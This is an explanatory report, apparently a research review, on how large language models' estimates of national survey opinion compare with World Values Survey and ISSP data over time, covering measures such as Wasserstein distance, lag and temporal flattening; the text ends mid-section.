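# Language models that encode a past version of a culture

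## What does it mean to say that a model represents a society's past?

A large language model is a computer program that learns to produce text from a very large body of text, most of which people wrote over many years. Along with grammar and facts, it acquires a picture of what people in different countries value and disapprove of. The values a society reports change over time, which is called value drift, and this opens a gap between the society and the model because the model stays the same until its developers train it again.

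Canadian attitudes to abortion are a simple case. Surveys show a marked shift between 1999 and 2022. Saha, Khurana and colleagues (2026), in *ChronoCulture*, asked Llama-3.3-70B, a model from Meta, to estimate how Canadians would answer the same question in each of those years, and the two estimates came out much alike. (The years are probably the outer limits of two survey rounds. Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026), in *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, date the Canadian interviews to 2000 and 2020.)

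Saying that a model "represents Canada's past" can be praise or a complaint. It is praise if the model describes the Canada of 1999 when someone asks about 1999, and a complaint if it does so when someone asks about Canada without naming a date. Llama's answers on abortion pose a different problem because they describe roughly the same Canada for both dates. Telling these cases apart requires some knowledge of how a model forms its picture of a society, a dated record of what people thought, and a way to measure the difference between two sets of answers.

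### How training fixes a picture in place

Developers build a model in two stages. In pretraining, the program processes web pages, books and other text, and adjusts billions of internal numbers, called parameters, to get better at predicting what comes next. In post-training, developers tune the model on instructions, human ratings and other feedback, which changes how it answers and can change which opinions its answers express. The parameters then stay fixed. The knowledge cutoff is the date of the newest text in the training data. Because the data mixes recent pages with pages that are twenty years old, the model's picture of the world may not match that date. Researchers therefore also use the term effective cutoff for the date that a model's knowledge fits best, which is often earlier.

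### What the surveys record

Most of the dated record comes from two survey programmes. The World Values Survey (WVS) began in 1981 and has covered almost 120 societies. According to the WVS, interviewers put a standard questionnaire to a nationally representative sample, with questions on democracy, religion, gender equality, work, family and other topics. The survey runs in waves that each take several years. Wave 4 ran from 1999 to 2004, and Wave 7 from 2017 to 2022, with Indian interviews from 2023 added later. In most countries the minimum is 1,200 completed interviews with adults in private households, according to the International Household Survey Network's survey catalogue. Each wave draws a new sample, so the WVS tracks populations rather than individual people.

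The International Social Survey Programme (ISSP) surveys one topic a year. Australia, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States founded it in 1984, and it now has 45 members, one per nation, according to ISSP's *Welcome to the International Social Survey Programme*. Topics such as religion, social inequality and family roles recur about once a decade. Under ISSP's rules for module design, two-thirds of a new module's items must come from earlier modules for it to count as a replication, which makes comparison across decades possible. The ISSP designs its questionnaire for people to fill in themselves, whereas the WVS mainly uses face-to-face interviews. This difference may matter for questions people find awkward to answer aloud.

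Both programmes' data lag behind the present. Wave 8 of the WVS started in January 2024 and its fieldwork plan extends to 2026, according to the Center for Political Studies' *World Values Survey (WVS)*, so Saha and colleagues had no Wave 8 data. The ISSP plans to release the final data from its 2025 module in August 2027, according to its *Work Orientations V*. A test using these surveys to judge whether a model is "current" therefore compares it with a society of several years ago, and a model that reflected more recent views would look wrong.

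The 1996 survey of Bangladesh shows how a national percentage depends on who was interviewed and what they were asked. IHSN's *World Values Survey 1996, Wave 3* (2021) records 1,525 interviews, all from August 1996. The organisers left out four of the country's 64 districts because they were hard to reach, and slightly oversampled towns. Men made up 55% of the sample, which the organisers attributed partly to shyness among some women. They also dropped some questions as socially unacceptable. They estimated the sampling error at plus or minus 2.6 percentage points, which doesn't account for any of these other problems.

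Daryani and colleagues found that missing questions cluster on politically and morally sensitive subjects, in authoritarian, religious and post-conflict societies. For Egypt, they lacked the items on God, abortion and homosexuality, which are the ones a reader would most want in a study of changing values.

The values people report to an interviewer are only one part of a culture, so a model could match every WVS answer for a country and still misrepresent its everyday norms. Saha and colleagues say that their data leave out everyday customs and material culture, and that a national figure can hide differences between regions and groups. *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* covers some of what is missing, mapping 150 unwritten rules about appropriate behaviour from a survey of 25,422 people in 90 societies.

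### Two axes, and how countries move along them

The WVS asks hundreds of questions, and researchers usually summarise the answers on a map devised by the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel. One axis runs from traditional to secular-rational values. A country sits towards the traditional end if its people say God is important in their lives, take strong pride in the nation, want more respect for authority, reject abortion, and value obedience and religious faith in children. The other runs from survival to self-expression values and draws on questions about happiness, trust in other people, willingness to sign a petition, acceptance of homosexuality, and whether order and stable prices should come before free speech and a greater say in government.

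Daryani and colleagues put each of these answers on a common scale and averaged them with equal weights to get a country's two coordinates. Most countries fall within about 0.70 units of zero on either axis, and the average country lies 0.40 units from the centre of the map. Readers can use these two numbers to judge whether a distance on the map is large or small.

According to the World Values Survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023), populations that grow richer, better educated and longer-lived tend to move towards secular and self-expressive values. The survey's term for this, "emancipatory moral progression", expresses a judgement as well as a finding. The pattern roughly describes the direction of change in many countries, but it is a much less reliable guide to any particular country.

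Values change at different speeds and in different directions across societies. On a scale from 0 to 1, Canadians' average rating of how justifiable homosexuality is rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in the first two decades of this century. Hong Kong's rose only from 0.29 to 0.44, although income per head roughly doubled in both places. Australia and Pakistan once gave similar answers about obedience but have since moved apart. Between their first and latest WVS surveys, the share of people who named it as an important quality in a child fell from 39% to 18% in Australia and rose from 32% to 49% in Pakistan.

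Some societies also reverse direction. Daryani and colleagues traced the paths of 40 countries across the map from about 1999 to 2023. They measured how straight each path was by dividing the distance between its start and end by the total distance travelled, so a country that returned to its starting point would score near zero. Ten countries, including Canada, Germany and Brazil, had moved in a consistent direction, four (Russia, Colombia, the Philippines and Cyprus) had barely moved, and six had reversed. India's path turned by 169 degrees at its 2012 survey, almost a full reversal.

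That leaves twenty countries, half the sample, whose paths the researchers could not classify with confidence, including the United States and China. The classification also depends on the cut-off for "barely moved", which Daryani and colleagues set at 0.13 units of travel per decade. At 0.16, at least eight more countries would count as stable, including Japan, which they list as a reversal. They did check each reversal against a separate index of values, and removed Vietnam from the list because its path on that index was almost straight. Still, the surveys often don't settle the shape of a country's recent history, and it is hard to fault a model for missing a turn that they leave in doubt.

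### Measuring the distance between two sets of answers

A point on the map averages answers across people and across questions, so changes on different questions can cancel out, and the spread of opinion within a country is lost. Saha and colleagues instead use the response distribution, the share of a population that chooses each answer to one survey question. Their benchmark has 10,360 pairs from 72 countries, each made up of an older and a newer distribution for the same question in the same country.

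One of these pairs comes from Bangladesh, where the WVS asked whether having the army rule is a good or bad way of governing the country. The last three columns of the table are cumulative, so each row gives the share who chose that option or a more favourable one.

| Answer | 1996 (%) | 2018 (%) | Running total, 1996 | Running total, 2018 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very good | 1.0 | 13.1 | 1.0 | 13.1 | 12.1 |
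| Fairly good | 5.8 | 25.9 | 6.8 | 39.0 | 32.2 |
| Fairly bad | 23.1 | 22.2 | 29.9 | 61.2 | 31.3 |
| Very bad | 70.1 | 38.9 | 100 | 100 | 0 |

The normalised Wasserstein distance turns the last column into a single number between 0 and 1. It measures how far one distribution must shift along the ordered scale to match the other. A respondent who moves from "very bad" to "fairly bad" adds one step, and a respondent who moves from "very bad" to "very good" adds three. For a question whose K options are evenly spaced, with F standing for the running totals as fractions of 1, the formula is:

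W = ( |F₁ − F′₁| + |F₂ − F′₂| + … + |F₍K−1₎ − F′₍K−1₎| ) ÷ (K − 1)

For Bangladesh the three differences are 0.121, 0.322 and 0.313. They sum to 0.756, and dividing that by the three steps on the scale gives a distance of 0.252. The average answer moved about three-quarters of a step towards approval of army rule. A distance of 1 would require everyone to move from one end of the scale to the other.

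Saha and colleagues call a change of 0.20 or more "very strong", and only 390 of their pairs reach it. They treat a change of up to 0.03 as stable, which covers 2,607 pairs. The 0.03 limit is sensible because when they drew two random samples of 500 people from the same distribution, the samples typically differed by 0.016 and could differ by a little over 0.03 by chance alone.

The percentages depend on which respondents are counted. The 70.1% who called army rule "very bad" in 1996 were 881 of 1,257 people, but the benchmark excludes another 268 who, according to IHSN, said they did not know. Including them lowers the figure to 58%. A change in how many people are willing to offer an opinion could therefore look like a change in opinion, though the shift in willingness would have to be very large to produce a gap as wide as Bangladesh's.

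Many tests of cultural knowledge mark a model right or wrong against the most common answer and ignore the distribution of answers. Such a test would find no change on the Bangladeshi question between 1996 and 2018, because "very bad" was the most common answer in both years, even though its share fell by more than 31 percentage points.

The opposite error, seeing a change where there may have been none, also occurs. The ISSP asked Americans how much conflict there was between the unemployed and people with jobs. The most common answer was "not very strong" in 1987, with 43.3%, and "strong" in 1992, with 40.4%. This switch is weak evidence that the country grew more divided, because the two answers were close in both years and sampling could account for the whole distance of 0.024 between the years.

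Both cases occur often enough to matter. The most common answer stayed the same in 68.2% of the pairs that had shifted, so a test that relied on it would miss most of the cultural change in the data. The most common answer changed in 8.5% of the stable pairs.

The distance has its own limitation, since it doesn't measure the direction of a change. A model that described Bangladeshis as turning against the army by 0.25 would still get a perfect score for the size of the change. Researchers who study change alignment, meaning how closely the change a model describes matches the change found in surveys, have to check direction and timing separately.

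### Three ways to get the date wrong

The Bangladeshi figures also help to separate three failures that are easy to run together.

Suppose someone asks a model about army rule in Bangladesh without giving a year, and the model returns the distribution of answers from the 1996 survey. Its implicit anchor, the survey year that an undated answer most resembles, is 1996. Its snapshot alignment, the match with the most recent survey, is poor, because the answer is 0.25 away from the 2018 figures. Newer information might well correct the outdated answer.

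Suppose the model returns the 2018 distribution for both 2018 and 1996. A test against only the latest survey would find no error, but the model would miss the change in Bangladesh over those twenty-two years. This is temporal flattening, a tendency to give nearly the same picture for different years. The repeated picture can be old, new or a blend. An even mixture of the two surveys, returned for both years, would differ from each by about 0.13. If a society has not changed, returning the same picture for both years is correct.

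A model's picture of a society may also fit no period. For example, a model might have 40% of Bangladeshis calling army rule very good, 30% fairly good, 20% fairly bad and 10% very bad. This matches neither survey, but it is closer to the 2018 figures (a distance of 0.29) than to the 1996 figures (0.54), so a researcher who reported only the nearest year would conclude that the model was up to date. Because even a bad answer has a nearest year, Saha and colleagues set aside, for each model, the quarter of question-and-country combinations where the undated estimate lies farthest from every available survey.

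An inaccurate model of a society can look like a model of its past. For example, a model that exaggerated the majority view and had 95% of Bangladeshis calling army rule very bad would be a distance of 0.11 from 1996 and 0.36 from 2018. The usual measure would place it in the 1990s, even if its training data contained no old documents.

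## Do models describe countries as they are now or as they were?

The most direct test is to ask a model about a country without giving a date and see which survey its answer most resembles. Three groups of researchers have done roughly this. One found that models match the most recent survey best, another found that more than half of their answers are closer to an earlier survey, and the third reported both. These findings are compatible, though they seem to conflict. They are hard to interpret, because an imprecise model could produce fairly similar numbers even if it had no tendency to be out of date.

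### How close models come to the latest survey

Daryani and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.8 from Anthropic, GPT-5.5 from OpenAI, Gemini 3.6 Flash from Google and Qwen3.6-Plus from Alibaba on 40 countries. A typical prompt told the model to consider adults living in Argentina, gave a WVS question with its answer options, and asked how likely one of those adults was to choose each option. Together, the ten questions they used determine a country's position on the cultural map. One question asks people to pick up to five qualities that children should learn at home. The researchers showed the models the whole list for this question, as an interviewer would, because picking one quality leaves fewer picks for the others. They asked each model each question ten times and averaged the results.

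Daryani and colleagues ask models for percentages instead of having them play an Argentine citizen many times. The differences between a model's repeated answers need not resemble the differences between people, and Daryani and colleagues cite Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, who found that stated percentages come closer to real survey results. Asking for percentages also separates a model's picture of Argentines from the opinions it would express if asked for its own.

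The researchers converted these percentages into a point on the map, using the same arithmetic as for the survey respondents, and measured its distance from the country's latest surveyed position. The average error was 0.153 for Gemini, 0.177 for Claude, 0.193 for GPT and 0.238 for Qwen. Placing every country at the centre of the map would give an average error of 0.40, so all four models were much more accurate than that. Gemini's lead over Claude could be due to chance, but Qwen was clearly the least accurate.

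Most of this accuracy comes from naming the country in the prompt. When the prompt mentioned only "a population of adults", the models' answers were 0.49 to 0.62 away from the countries' true positions. These answers were much like the ones the models gave for Uruguay, Argentina or the United States, or, for Qwen, Taiwan and Singapore.

Averaged over the four models, the error was smallest for Iran (0.09), followed by Brazil, Kyrgyzstan, Russia and the Philippines. It was largest for Thailand (0.40), followed by South Korea, Japan, Taiwan and Egypt, all above 0.30. A shortage of text does not obviously explain the larger errors. Daryani and colleagues note that there is plenty of Japanese and Korean on the web, and there is presumably far less Kyrgyz. The survey's own estimate for Egypt is less reliable because some survey questions are missing there.

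Errors of this size are small enough for researchers to tell most countries apart, but often too large for them to tell one decade from another. At least twelve of the 40 countries moved less than 0.15 units per decade, less than the most accurate model's average error. This makes it difficult to date a model's description of a country by finding the survey it most closely matches, as all three studies do in some form.

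### Which survey fits an undated answer best

*On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2025) compares models with Waves 5, 6 and 7 of the World Values Survey (WVS), which ran between 2005 and 2022. It uses the 75 opinion questions that all three waves share. The score is one minus the normalised Wasserstein distance, averaged over the questions, so a perfect match scores 1. The study found that models matched Wave 7, the latest of the three, most closely, and that scores varied least between countries in that wave.

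This evidence is weaker than it sounds. The prompts named no country and asked only how humans might respond, so the researchers were comparing one general-purpose answer with many different societies. They also kept only the countries that this answer already fitted. They scored the average answer of everyone surveyed against each country, and kept a country if the model's score came within 0.02 of that. Five models had at least five such countries each: Qwen2.5, Llama 3, GPT-4, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1. Three others had too few and were dropped. Eleven countries remained in all, including Australia, Germany, Japan, the United States and Uruguay, but none in Africa, the Middle East or South Asia.

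Another problem is that Liu and colleagues used Wave 7 to choose the countries. Most models scored below the human average nearly everywhere, so a country usually had to fit the model unusually well in Wave 7 to be included. This selection partly explains why these countries fit best in Wave 7. Several of them, such as Germany, Taiwan and the Netherlands, have also moved steadily in one direction since about 2005, and may simply have moved towards the model's fixed answer. Liu and colleagues suggest instead that recent human raters and the growth of social media pull models towards the present. That may well be true, but they didn't test it.

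Daryani and colleagues named the country in each prompt but not the year, which makes a better test. They limited this part to the 36 countries whose positions had shifted appreciably between surveys. On average, every model placed countries closest to their position in the most recent survey and farther from their position in each earlier one. Gemini's average distance was 0.155 from the latest survey, 0.186 from the one before and 0.226 from the one before that. For Claude, the first two distances were nearly equal, at 0.180 and 0.184.

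Counting countries instead of averaging distances gives a different picture. The latest survey wave was the closest match for 13 of the 36 countries with Claude (36%), 15 with GPT (42%), 20 with Gemini (56%) and 21 with Qwen (58%). For the other countries, an earlier wave was the closest match.

Both results can hold because an average, unlike a count, reflects how much closer one survey is than the other. One country that has changed a lot can therefore outweigh several that have hardly changed. For example, the model's placement might be 0.10 from the latest survey and 0.30 from the previous one in one country, and 0.20 from the latest and 0.18 from the previous one in two others. The average distance would be 0.17 for the latest survey and 0.22 for the previous one, so the latest would fit better on average, even though the previous survey is closer in two of the three countries.

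Of Claude's 36 anchors, 13 are for Wave 7 (the latest), 11 for Wave 6, 8 for Wave 5 and 4 for Wave 4. Wave 7 is the most common anchor, but the three earlier waves together account for 23.

Saha and colleagues got a similar result from individual questions, with six other models: Llama-3.3-70B, GPT-4o, GPT-5.4, DeepSeek-V3 and two versions of Qwen. They compared each undated answer with every survey year available for that question and country. Across the six models, the newest year was the closest match in 46 to 48% of cases, the oldest in 37 to 38%, and a year in between in the rest.

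### How much of the lag is chance?

Daryani and colleagues also calculated how many years separate each country's latest survey from the survey that the model's answer most resembles. The average lag was 7.0 years for Claude, 6.0 for GPT, 4.7 for Qwen and 4.5 for Gemini. Claude's average does not show that it describes the world as it was seven years before the latest surveys.

This lag is a flawed measure because it can't be negative. If a model places Germany too far back along the path it has travelled, the nearest survey may be an earlier one, and the model gets a lag of several years. If the model places Germany equally far ahead of its latest position, the nearest survey is still the latest one, and the lag is zero. Only backward errors add to the average, so any imprecise model will show a positive average lag. Overshooting is plausible, since three of the four models placed countries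 closer to the self-expression end of the map than the surveys do. The researchers report that all four lags differ significantly from zero, but an average lag of zero would require every country to match its latest survey.

A more useful comparison is with a model that picks a survey at random. The following is this report's own calculation, based on the study's list of countries and waves. With three waves to choose from, lags of 0, 1 and 2 waves are equally likely, so the average is 1.0. With four waves it is 1.5. Of the 36 countries, 22 have three waves and 14 have four, which gives:

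(22 × 1.0 + 14 × 1.5) ÷ 36 = 1.19 waves

The latest wave would be closest in 30% of countries. A similar calculation for 28 of the 36 countries gives an average lag of about 8.3 years.

| Model | Countries closest to the latest wave | Mean lag (years) | Mean lag (waves) | 95% interval (waves) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 56% | 4.5 | 0.67 | 0.39 to 0.94 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 58% | 4.7 | 0.69 | 0.39 to 1.03 |
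| GPT-5.5 | 42% | 6.0 | 0.89 | 0.61 to 1.19 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 36% | 7.0 | 0.97 | 0.69 to 1.25 |
| Random choice | 30% | about 8.3 | 1.19 | |

All four models have shorter lags than random choice would produce, so if anything their answers lean towards recent surveys. The difference is clear for Gemini and Qwen. GPT's interval reaches up to the random figure and Claude's includes it, so on this measure Claude's anchors are hard to distinguish from randomly chosen waves. The intervals are wide because there are only 36 countries, and this result doesn't rule out that Claude's answers also lean towards recent surveys.

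Random choice represents a model with no information about the date. A model that is right about the present on average, but imprecise, can also appear to lag. Suppose a country has moved in a straight line and in equal steps through three surveys, and the model's estimates along that line follow a bell curve centred on the latest survey, with a standard deviation of one step. The latest survey would then be the closest 69% of the time, the middle one 24% and the oldest 7%. The average lag would be 0.38 waves, even though the model is not out of date. If the standard deviation were two steps, the average lag would be 0.63 waves, not far below the figures for Gemini and Qwen.

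So some part of every lag in the table comes from the models' imprecision. The size of that part depends on how large the errors are relative to the distance between a country's positions in successive surveys, which varies by country. Uruguay moved about 0.21 units between 2006 and 2022, or roughly 0.11 from one survey to the next. This is smaller than any of the models' average errors, so for a country like Uruguay, which survey is nearest depends heavily on the direction of the model's error.

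Lag also does not correspond to accuracy. Qwen has the largest placement errors and one of the shortest lags, while Claude is the second most accurate model and has the longest lag. One possible reason for Claude's long lag is that it places countries too close together. Along the axis from traditional to secular values, the spread of its placements is only 65% of the spread in the surveys. Placing a secular country too close to the middle makes it look more like it did in the past, whatever the age of the model's training data. The same error would make the description of a traditional country that has been growing more secular seem more recent.

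A fairer measure would record where a model's placement falls along a country's path and allow placements beyond the latest survey. Errors toward the past and the future could then cancel out, and any remaining lag would be evidence that the model describes the country as it used to be. None of the three studies reports such a measure.

Saha and colleagues compare one of their models, Llama-3.3-70B, with "equal choice", in which every available survey year is equally likely to be the closest match. The most recent year was the closest match for 54.6% of questions with two survey years, against 50% under equal choice, and for 36.3% of questions with three or more, against 30.9%. Across both groups, the figure was 45.9% for Llama and about 41% under equal choice.

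Llama's undated answers resemble an earlier year 54% of the time, compared with 59% if the year were picked at random. This suggests a slight bias toward the present, so the 54% figure isn't evidence that the model favors the past.

Imprecision again partly explains why the preference looks so slight. In 79% of the benchmark's pairs, opinion shifted by less than 0.10 on the normalised Wasserstein distance. Where two survey years were available, Llama's answer was typically 0.079 away from even the nearer one. The wording of the prompt matters about as much. In a separate check on 300 pairs, Saha and colleagues changed the instructions but not the survey questions, for example by asking the model to imagine 100 adults. Llama's answers moved by 0.06 to 0.07 on average, as much as many countries' opinions moved in a decade or more.

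Liu and colleagues found their results more robust. When they shuffled the answer options or changed the examples in the prompt, each model's scores across countries still correlated with the original ones at 0.97 or higher. This shows that the ranking of countries is stable, but the ranking could stay the same even if every answer shifted enough to change which wave was nearest.

The nearest survey year therefore helps show how old a model's view of a country is mainly where opinion has changed a lot, as it has on army rule in Bangladesh. For most questions and countries, it is of little use.

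### The latest survey is itself old

So far, this report has treated the most recent survey as the present. In at least 20 of the 40 countries that Daryani and colleagues studied, the interviews for that survey took place in 2017 or 2018. The American interviews took place in 2017. A model that matched them perfectly would have a measured lag of zero, but in 2026 it would be describing the United States as it was nine years earlier. If its closest match were the 2011 American survey, the measured lag would be six years and the actual lag fifteen.

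The age of the surveys hardly matters for countries where values change slowly, but it matters a good deal for Canada and Taiwan, where values have moved consistently in one direction, and for India, where surveyed values reversed direction.

Newer data are being collected. Researchers in South Africa have finished collecting Wave 8 answers and passed them to the WVS, according to Riksbankens Jubileumsfond's *Tracking the Pulse of the People*. Universitas Sebelas Maret's *World Values Survey Indonesia Wave 8* describes completed work in Indonesia, one of the countries whose path reversed. In Europe, the WVS and its sister programme, the European Values Study, agreed to run a joint survey in 2026 (European Values Study, 2023). Interviews began in the first country in December 2025, according to the European Values Study's *Survey 2026*.

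Boukes's *World Value Survey* describes a Dutch panel that allows comparisons of the same people's answers in 2012, 2020 and 2026. The panel could help show whether the country changed because individuals changed their minds or because younger people replaced older ones, which most other World Values Survey data can't show.

None of these data came out in time for the three studies, and the World Values Survey's news page listed no Wave 8 release as of May 2026.

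The exact errors and lags in these three studies come from models that their developers have since replaced. By December 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Alibaba had all released successors to the four models that Daryani and colleagues tested. Most of the models in the other two studies are older still, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are several generations behind.

Saha and colleagues found little sign that newer models have a more recent picture of countries. They tested an older and a newer model from both OpenAI and Alibaba. The newest survey year was the closest match in 47.3% of cases for GPT-4o (2024) and 45.9% for GPT-5.4 (2026). For Qwen, the share rose from 46.2% for Qwen3.5-35B to 47.7% for the newer Qwen3.8-Flash. Differences this small mean little, given how much chance affects this measure. The benchmark also stops in 2022, so it couldn't show whether the newer models had absorbed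 later changes.

Wave 8 should allow a cleaner test, at least for a while. The WVS publishes its results freely, so Wave 7 percentages may be in a model's training data, and a good match could reflect those survey tables rather than what the model learned from other text. Wave 8 results can't be in the training data of any model whose training ended before they came out.

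## Can models tell how a society has changed?

A model can match the latest survey of a country and still misdescribe how the country got there. To test change alignment, researchers ask a model about the same country at two or more dates, then compare the movement between its answers with the movement between the surveys. Two groups have done this, and both found temporal flattening: the models' answers for different years usually differ by less than the surveys do. The models also report some change where the surveys found almost none, so their picture isn't simply frozen. (The term is still unsettled. *Temporal Flattening in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) uses it for model-written text that fails to evolve over the years as a human author's writing does.)

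### Asking the same question for two dates

ChronoCulture, the benchmark from Saha and colleagues, uses 408 questions that the WVS or the ISSP repeated with the same ordered answer options. For each question and country, the researchers paired the oldest available survey with the newest, provided that at least 500 people had answered each time. This produced the 10,360 pairs from 72 countries.

One pair comes from France, where the ISSP asked whether people worry too much about the environment and not enough about prices and jobs. A model gets this question in two separate prompts, which differ only in the year (2010 or 2020). Each time it must estimate the percentage of French people who chose each of the five answers.

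A poor result could just mean that the model has little information about French opinion on the environment, so the researchers removed the quarter of questions where a model's undated answer was farthest from every survey. This left 7,767 pairs per model. Questions with more survey years have more chances of a close match, so the researchers ranked each question only against others with the same number of years. With Llama, the main patterns were the same whether they kept every pair or only the closest half.

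Saha and colleagues call the distance between the two surveys the human shift, and the distance between the model's two answers the model shift. Dividing the model shift by the human shift gives the share of the change that the model captured. The example below uses the Bangladeshi question about army rule, which had a human shift of 0.252. The survey figures are real, and the model's answers are hypothetical.

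| Answer | Survey, 1996 (%) | Model, asked about 1996 (%) | Survey, 2018 (%) | Model, asked about 2018 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very good | 1.0 | 5 | 13.1 | 8 |
| Fairly good | 5.8 | 20 | 25.9 | 27 |
| Fairly bad | 23.1 | 35 | 22.2 | 33 |
| Very bad | 70.1 | 40 | 38.9 | 32 |

Between the model's two answers, the running totals rise by 0.03, 0.10 and 0.08. These sum to 0.21, and dividing by the three steps on the scale gives a model shift of 0.07. The ratio is then:

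0.07 ÷ 0.252 = 0.28

The model captured 28% of the change. To check the direction, the researchers compare the model's three differences with the survey's (0.121, 0.322 and 0.313) using cosine similarity, which is 1 if the two sets of differences are in the same proportions and −1 if they are exactly opposed. The similarity is above 0.99, so the model's differences are in almost exactly the right direction but much too small.

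The model's answer for 2018 is closer to the 2018 survey (a distance of 0.05) than to the 1996 survey (0.24), as it should be. But its answer for 1996 is also closer to the 2018 survey (0.08) than to the 1996 survey (0.17). Saha and colleagues call a pair of answers "separated" only if each answer is closer to its own year's survey, so this pair would not count as separated.

### Both answers usually fit the same survey

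Models fail in the same way on most real pairs. Among pairs where opinion had shifted by more than 0.03, both of a model's answers were closer to the same year's survey in 80 to 87% of cases, depending on the model. Each answer was closer to its own year's survey in only 9 to 15% of cases, and to the other year's survey in the rest.

These figures exaggerate the flattening somewhat. Suppose the average answer in a country rises from 0.40 to 0.46 on a scale from 0 to 1, and a model puts it at 0.50 and then 0.56. The model has captured the whole change, but both of its answers are closer to the newer survey because both are too high. This probably happens often, since most shifts in the benchmark are small compared with the models' errors. Such errors matter less where opinion moved by 0.20 or more, and the separated share there rises to between 19 and 30%. That is still a minority, so the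 flattening is real.

Saha and colleagues also counted how often both of a model's answers came within 0.10 of the matching surveys. GPT-5.4 did best, but its rate fell from 80% for stable pairs to 37% for pairs with a strong shift (0.10 to 0.20) and 20% for those with a very strong one. Some of this decline is arithmetic, since a single answer cannot be within 0.10 of both surveys when they are more than 0.20 apart.

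A useful comparison is a model that ignores the date and gives its undated answer for both years. For pairs where opinion was stable or shifted moderately, which make up more than three-quarters of the total, the undated answer was accurate for both years more often than the dated answers were. For very strong shifts, it was never accurate for both years, while the dated answers were in 10 to 20% of cases. By this measure, including the year in the prompt helped only where opinion had changed a lot.

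### The right direction, but too little movement

The table gives the median ratio and median cosine similarity for moderate shifts (0.03 to 0.10) and very strong ones. Both medians exclude pairs where the model gave identical answers for the two years. The last column shows how common those pairs were.

| Model | Ratio, moderate | Ratio, very strong | Direction, moderate | Direction, very strong | Identical answers, very strong |
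|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.84 | 0.39 | 0.22 | 0.88 | 17% |
| GPT-4o | 0.80 | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.91 | 28% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.60 | 0.26 | 0.45 | 0.92 | 10% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.86 | 28% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 0.86 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.91 | 28% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.95 | 0.27 | 0.46 | 0.84 | 33% |

When opinion had changed a great deal, models that changed their answers usually moved them in the right direction, but only about a quarter to two-fifths as far as opinion had moved. The higher ratios for moderate changes overstate the models' accuracy, because the direction was often wrong.

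The models also changed their answers when they shouldn't have. In 30 to 36% of stable pairs, a model's two answers differed by more than 0.03. When the same prompts were repeated, 90.5% of Llama's answers were identical to those from the first run, so most of the difference must come from the change of year rather than random variation between runs.

Researchers who use models to simulate individual survey respondents could also mistake inconsistent answers for a change in public opinion. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) compared simulated people with real ones who had answered the same questions twice, ten days apart. About 8% of the real answers crossed the midpoint of the scale, compared with 15 to 18% of the answers from a Qwen model using standard simulation methods. The model's answers changed because it was inconsistent,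 not because of a new date.

GPT-5.4 was accurate for both years more often than the older GPT-4o (20% against 14%), yet it has the lowest ratio for very strong shifts. This is partly because the median leaves out cases where a model gave the same answer for both years, and GPT-5.4 often made a small change where GPT-4o made none.

### Better on families than on politics

The models tracked large changes in opinion much better on some topics than on others. Where opinion had shifted strongly or very strongly, they were accurate for both years on 40% of ISSP questions about family, but on only 17% of WVS questions about democracy and political engagement. They were accurate on 71% of the WVS questions on these subjects where opinion had stayed stable, so they didn't lack information about democracy in general. The family questions had the largest average shift of any ISSP topic among these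 large shifts, so they weren't easier because opinion had moved less.

The gap between topics is even wider for the direction of change. When the models changed their answers, they moved them in the right direction 94% of the time on family, but 45 to 52% of the time on democracy, social inequality and work, which is about chance.

Accuracy shows a similar gap between regions. On WVS questions with stable opinion, it was 71 to 73% in Western countries, the Middle East and North Africa, and sub-Saharan Africa. After large shifts, it was 35% in Western countries but 16% in the Middle East and North Africa and in South and Southeast Asia. The models got the direction right for 75 to 77% of large shifts in Western countries and Latin America, but for only 43% in sub-Saharan Africa. The accuracy gap is smaller in the ISSP data, with 30% for Western countries and 23 to 29% elsewhere.

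A model could produce much of this pattern by predicting that every society becomes more secular, tolerant and individualistic over time. *Worldwide divergence of values* (Jackson and Medvedev, 2024) analysed surveys of 76 countries from 1981 to 2022. On the seven questions where countries diverged most, including homosexuality, divorce and childhood obedience, Europe, Oceania and the Americas became steadily more liberal, while the averages for Asia and Africa stayed about the same. The general prediction would therefore work well for family life in Western countries and badly for Bangladesh, where people became more favourable to army rule. Saha and colleagues did not test this explanation, but the other study provides a way to test it.

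### Following a country across the map

Daryani and colleagues asked their four models about each country in each of the three or four years it had been surveyed. They plotted each set of answers as a point on the cultural map, so they could compare the path of a model's answers over time with the path of the survey results.

The share of a country's change that a model reproduces can be measured by dividing the distance between the start and end of the model's path by the distance the country really moved. For the ten countries that had moved in a consistent direction, the median ratio was lowest for Claude (0.45) and highest for Qwen (0.68), with Gemini (0.56) and GPT (0.58) in between, so the models reproduced about half to two-thirds of the movement. Across all 36 countries with appreciable movement, the medians were higher (0.61 to 0.90), but that comparison is less reliable because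 a country on a winding path can end up close to where it started, so even a small movement by the model produces a large ratio.

The four stable countries moved a median of 0.097 units between their first and last surveys. The models' estimates moved farther, ranging from 0.113 units for Gemini to 0.170 for GPT. Four countries are too few to establish much, and since a distance can't be negative, random errors alone would add some movement. But the result is consistent with the false changes in ChronoCulture's much larger set of stable pairs.

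The models did well on overall direction. The angle between a model's movement and the country's real movement was less than 90 degrees for 83 to 92% of countries. But nearly all the countries in the sample had moved the same way, towards secular and self-expression values, so a model that moved every country in that direction would score well without any information about a particular one. *Cultures and Persons* describes a similar trend in Welzel's analyses, where emancipative values rose in almost all the nations sampled, fastest in knowledge economies.

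### Testing whether models know when change happened

Daryani and colleagues shuffled the models' movements to separate the general trend from real knowledge of a country's path. For example, a country with three surveys has two steps between them, and it might have become more secular during the first and more self-expressive during the second.

The researchers compare each of the model's steps with the country's step over the same years, using cosine similarity, and average the results. They then shuffle the model's steps, so that its first step is compared with the country's second, and calculate the score again. The average shuffled score measures how much the model agrees with the country without the right timing. They subtract this from the original score and call the difference the timing signal.

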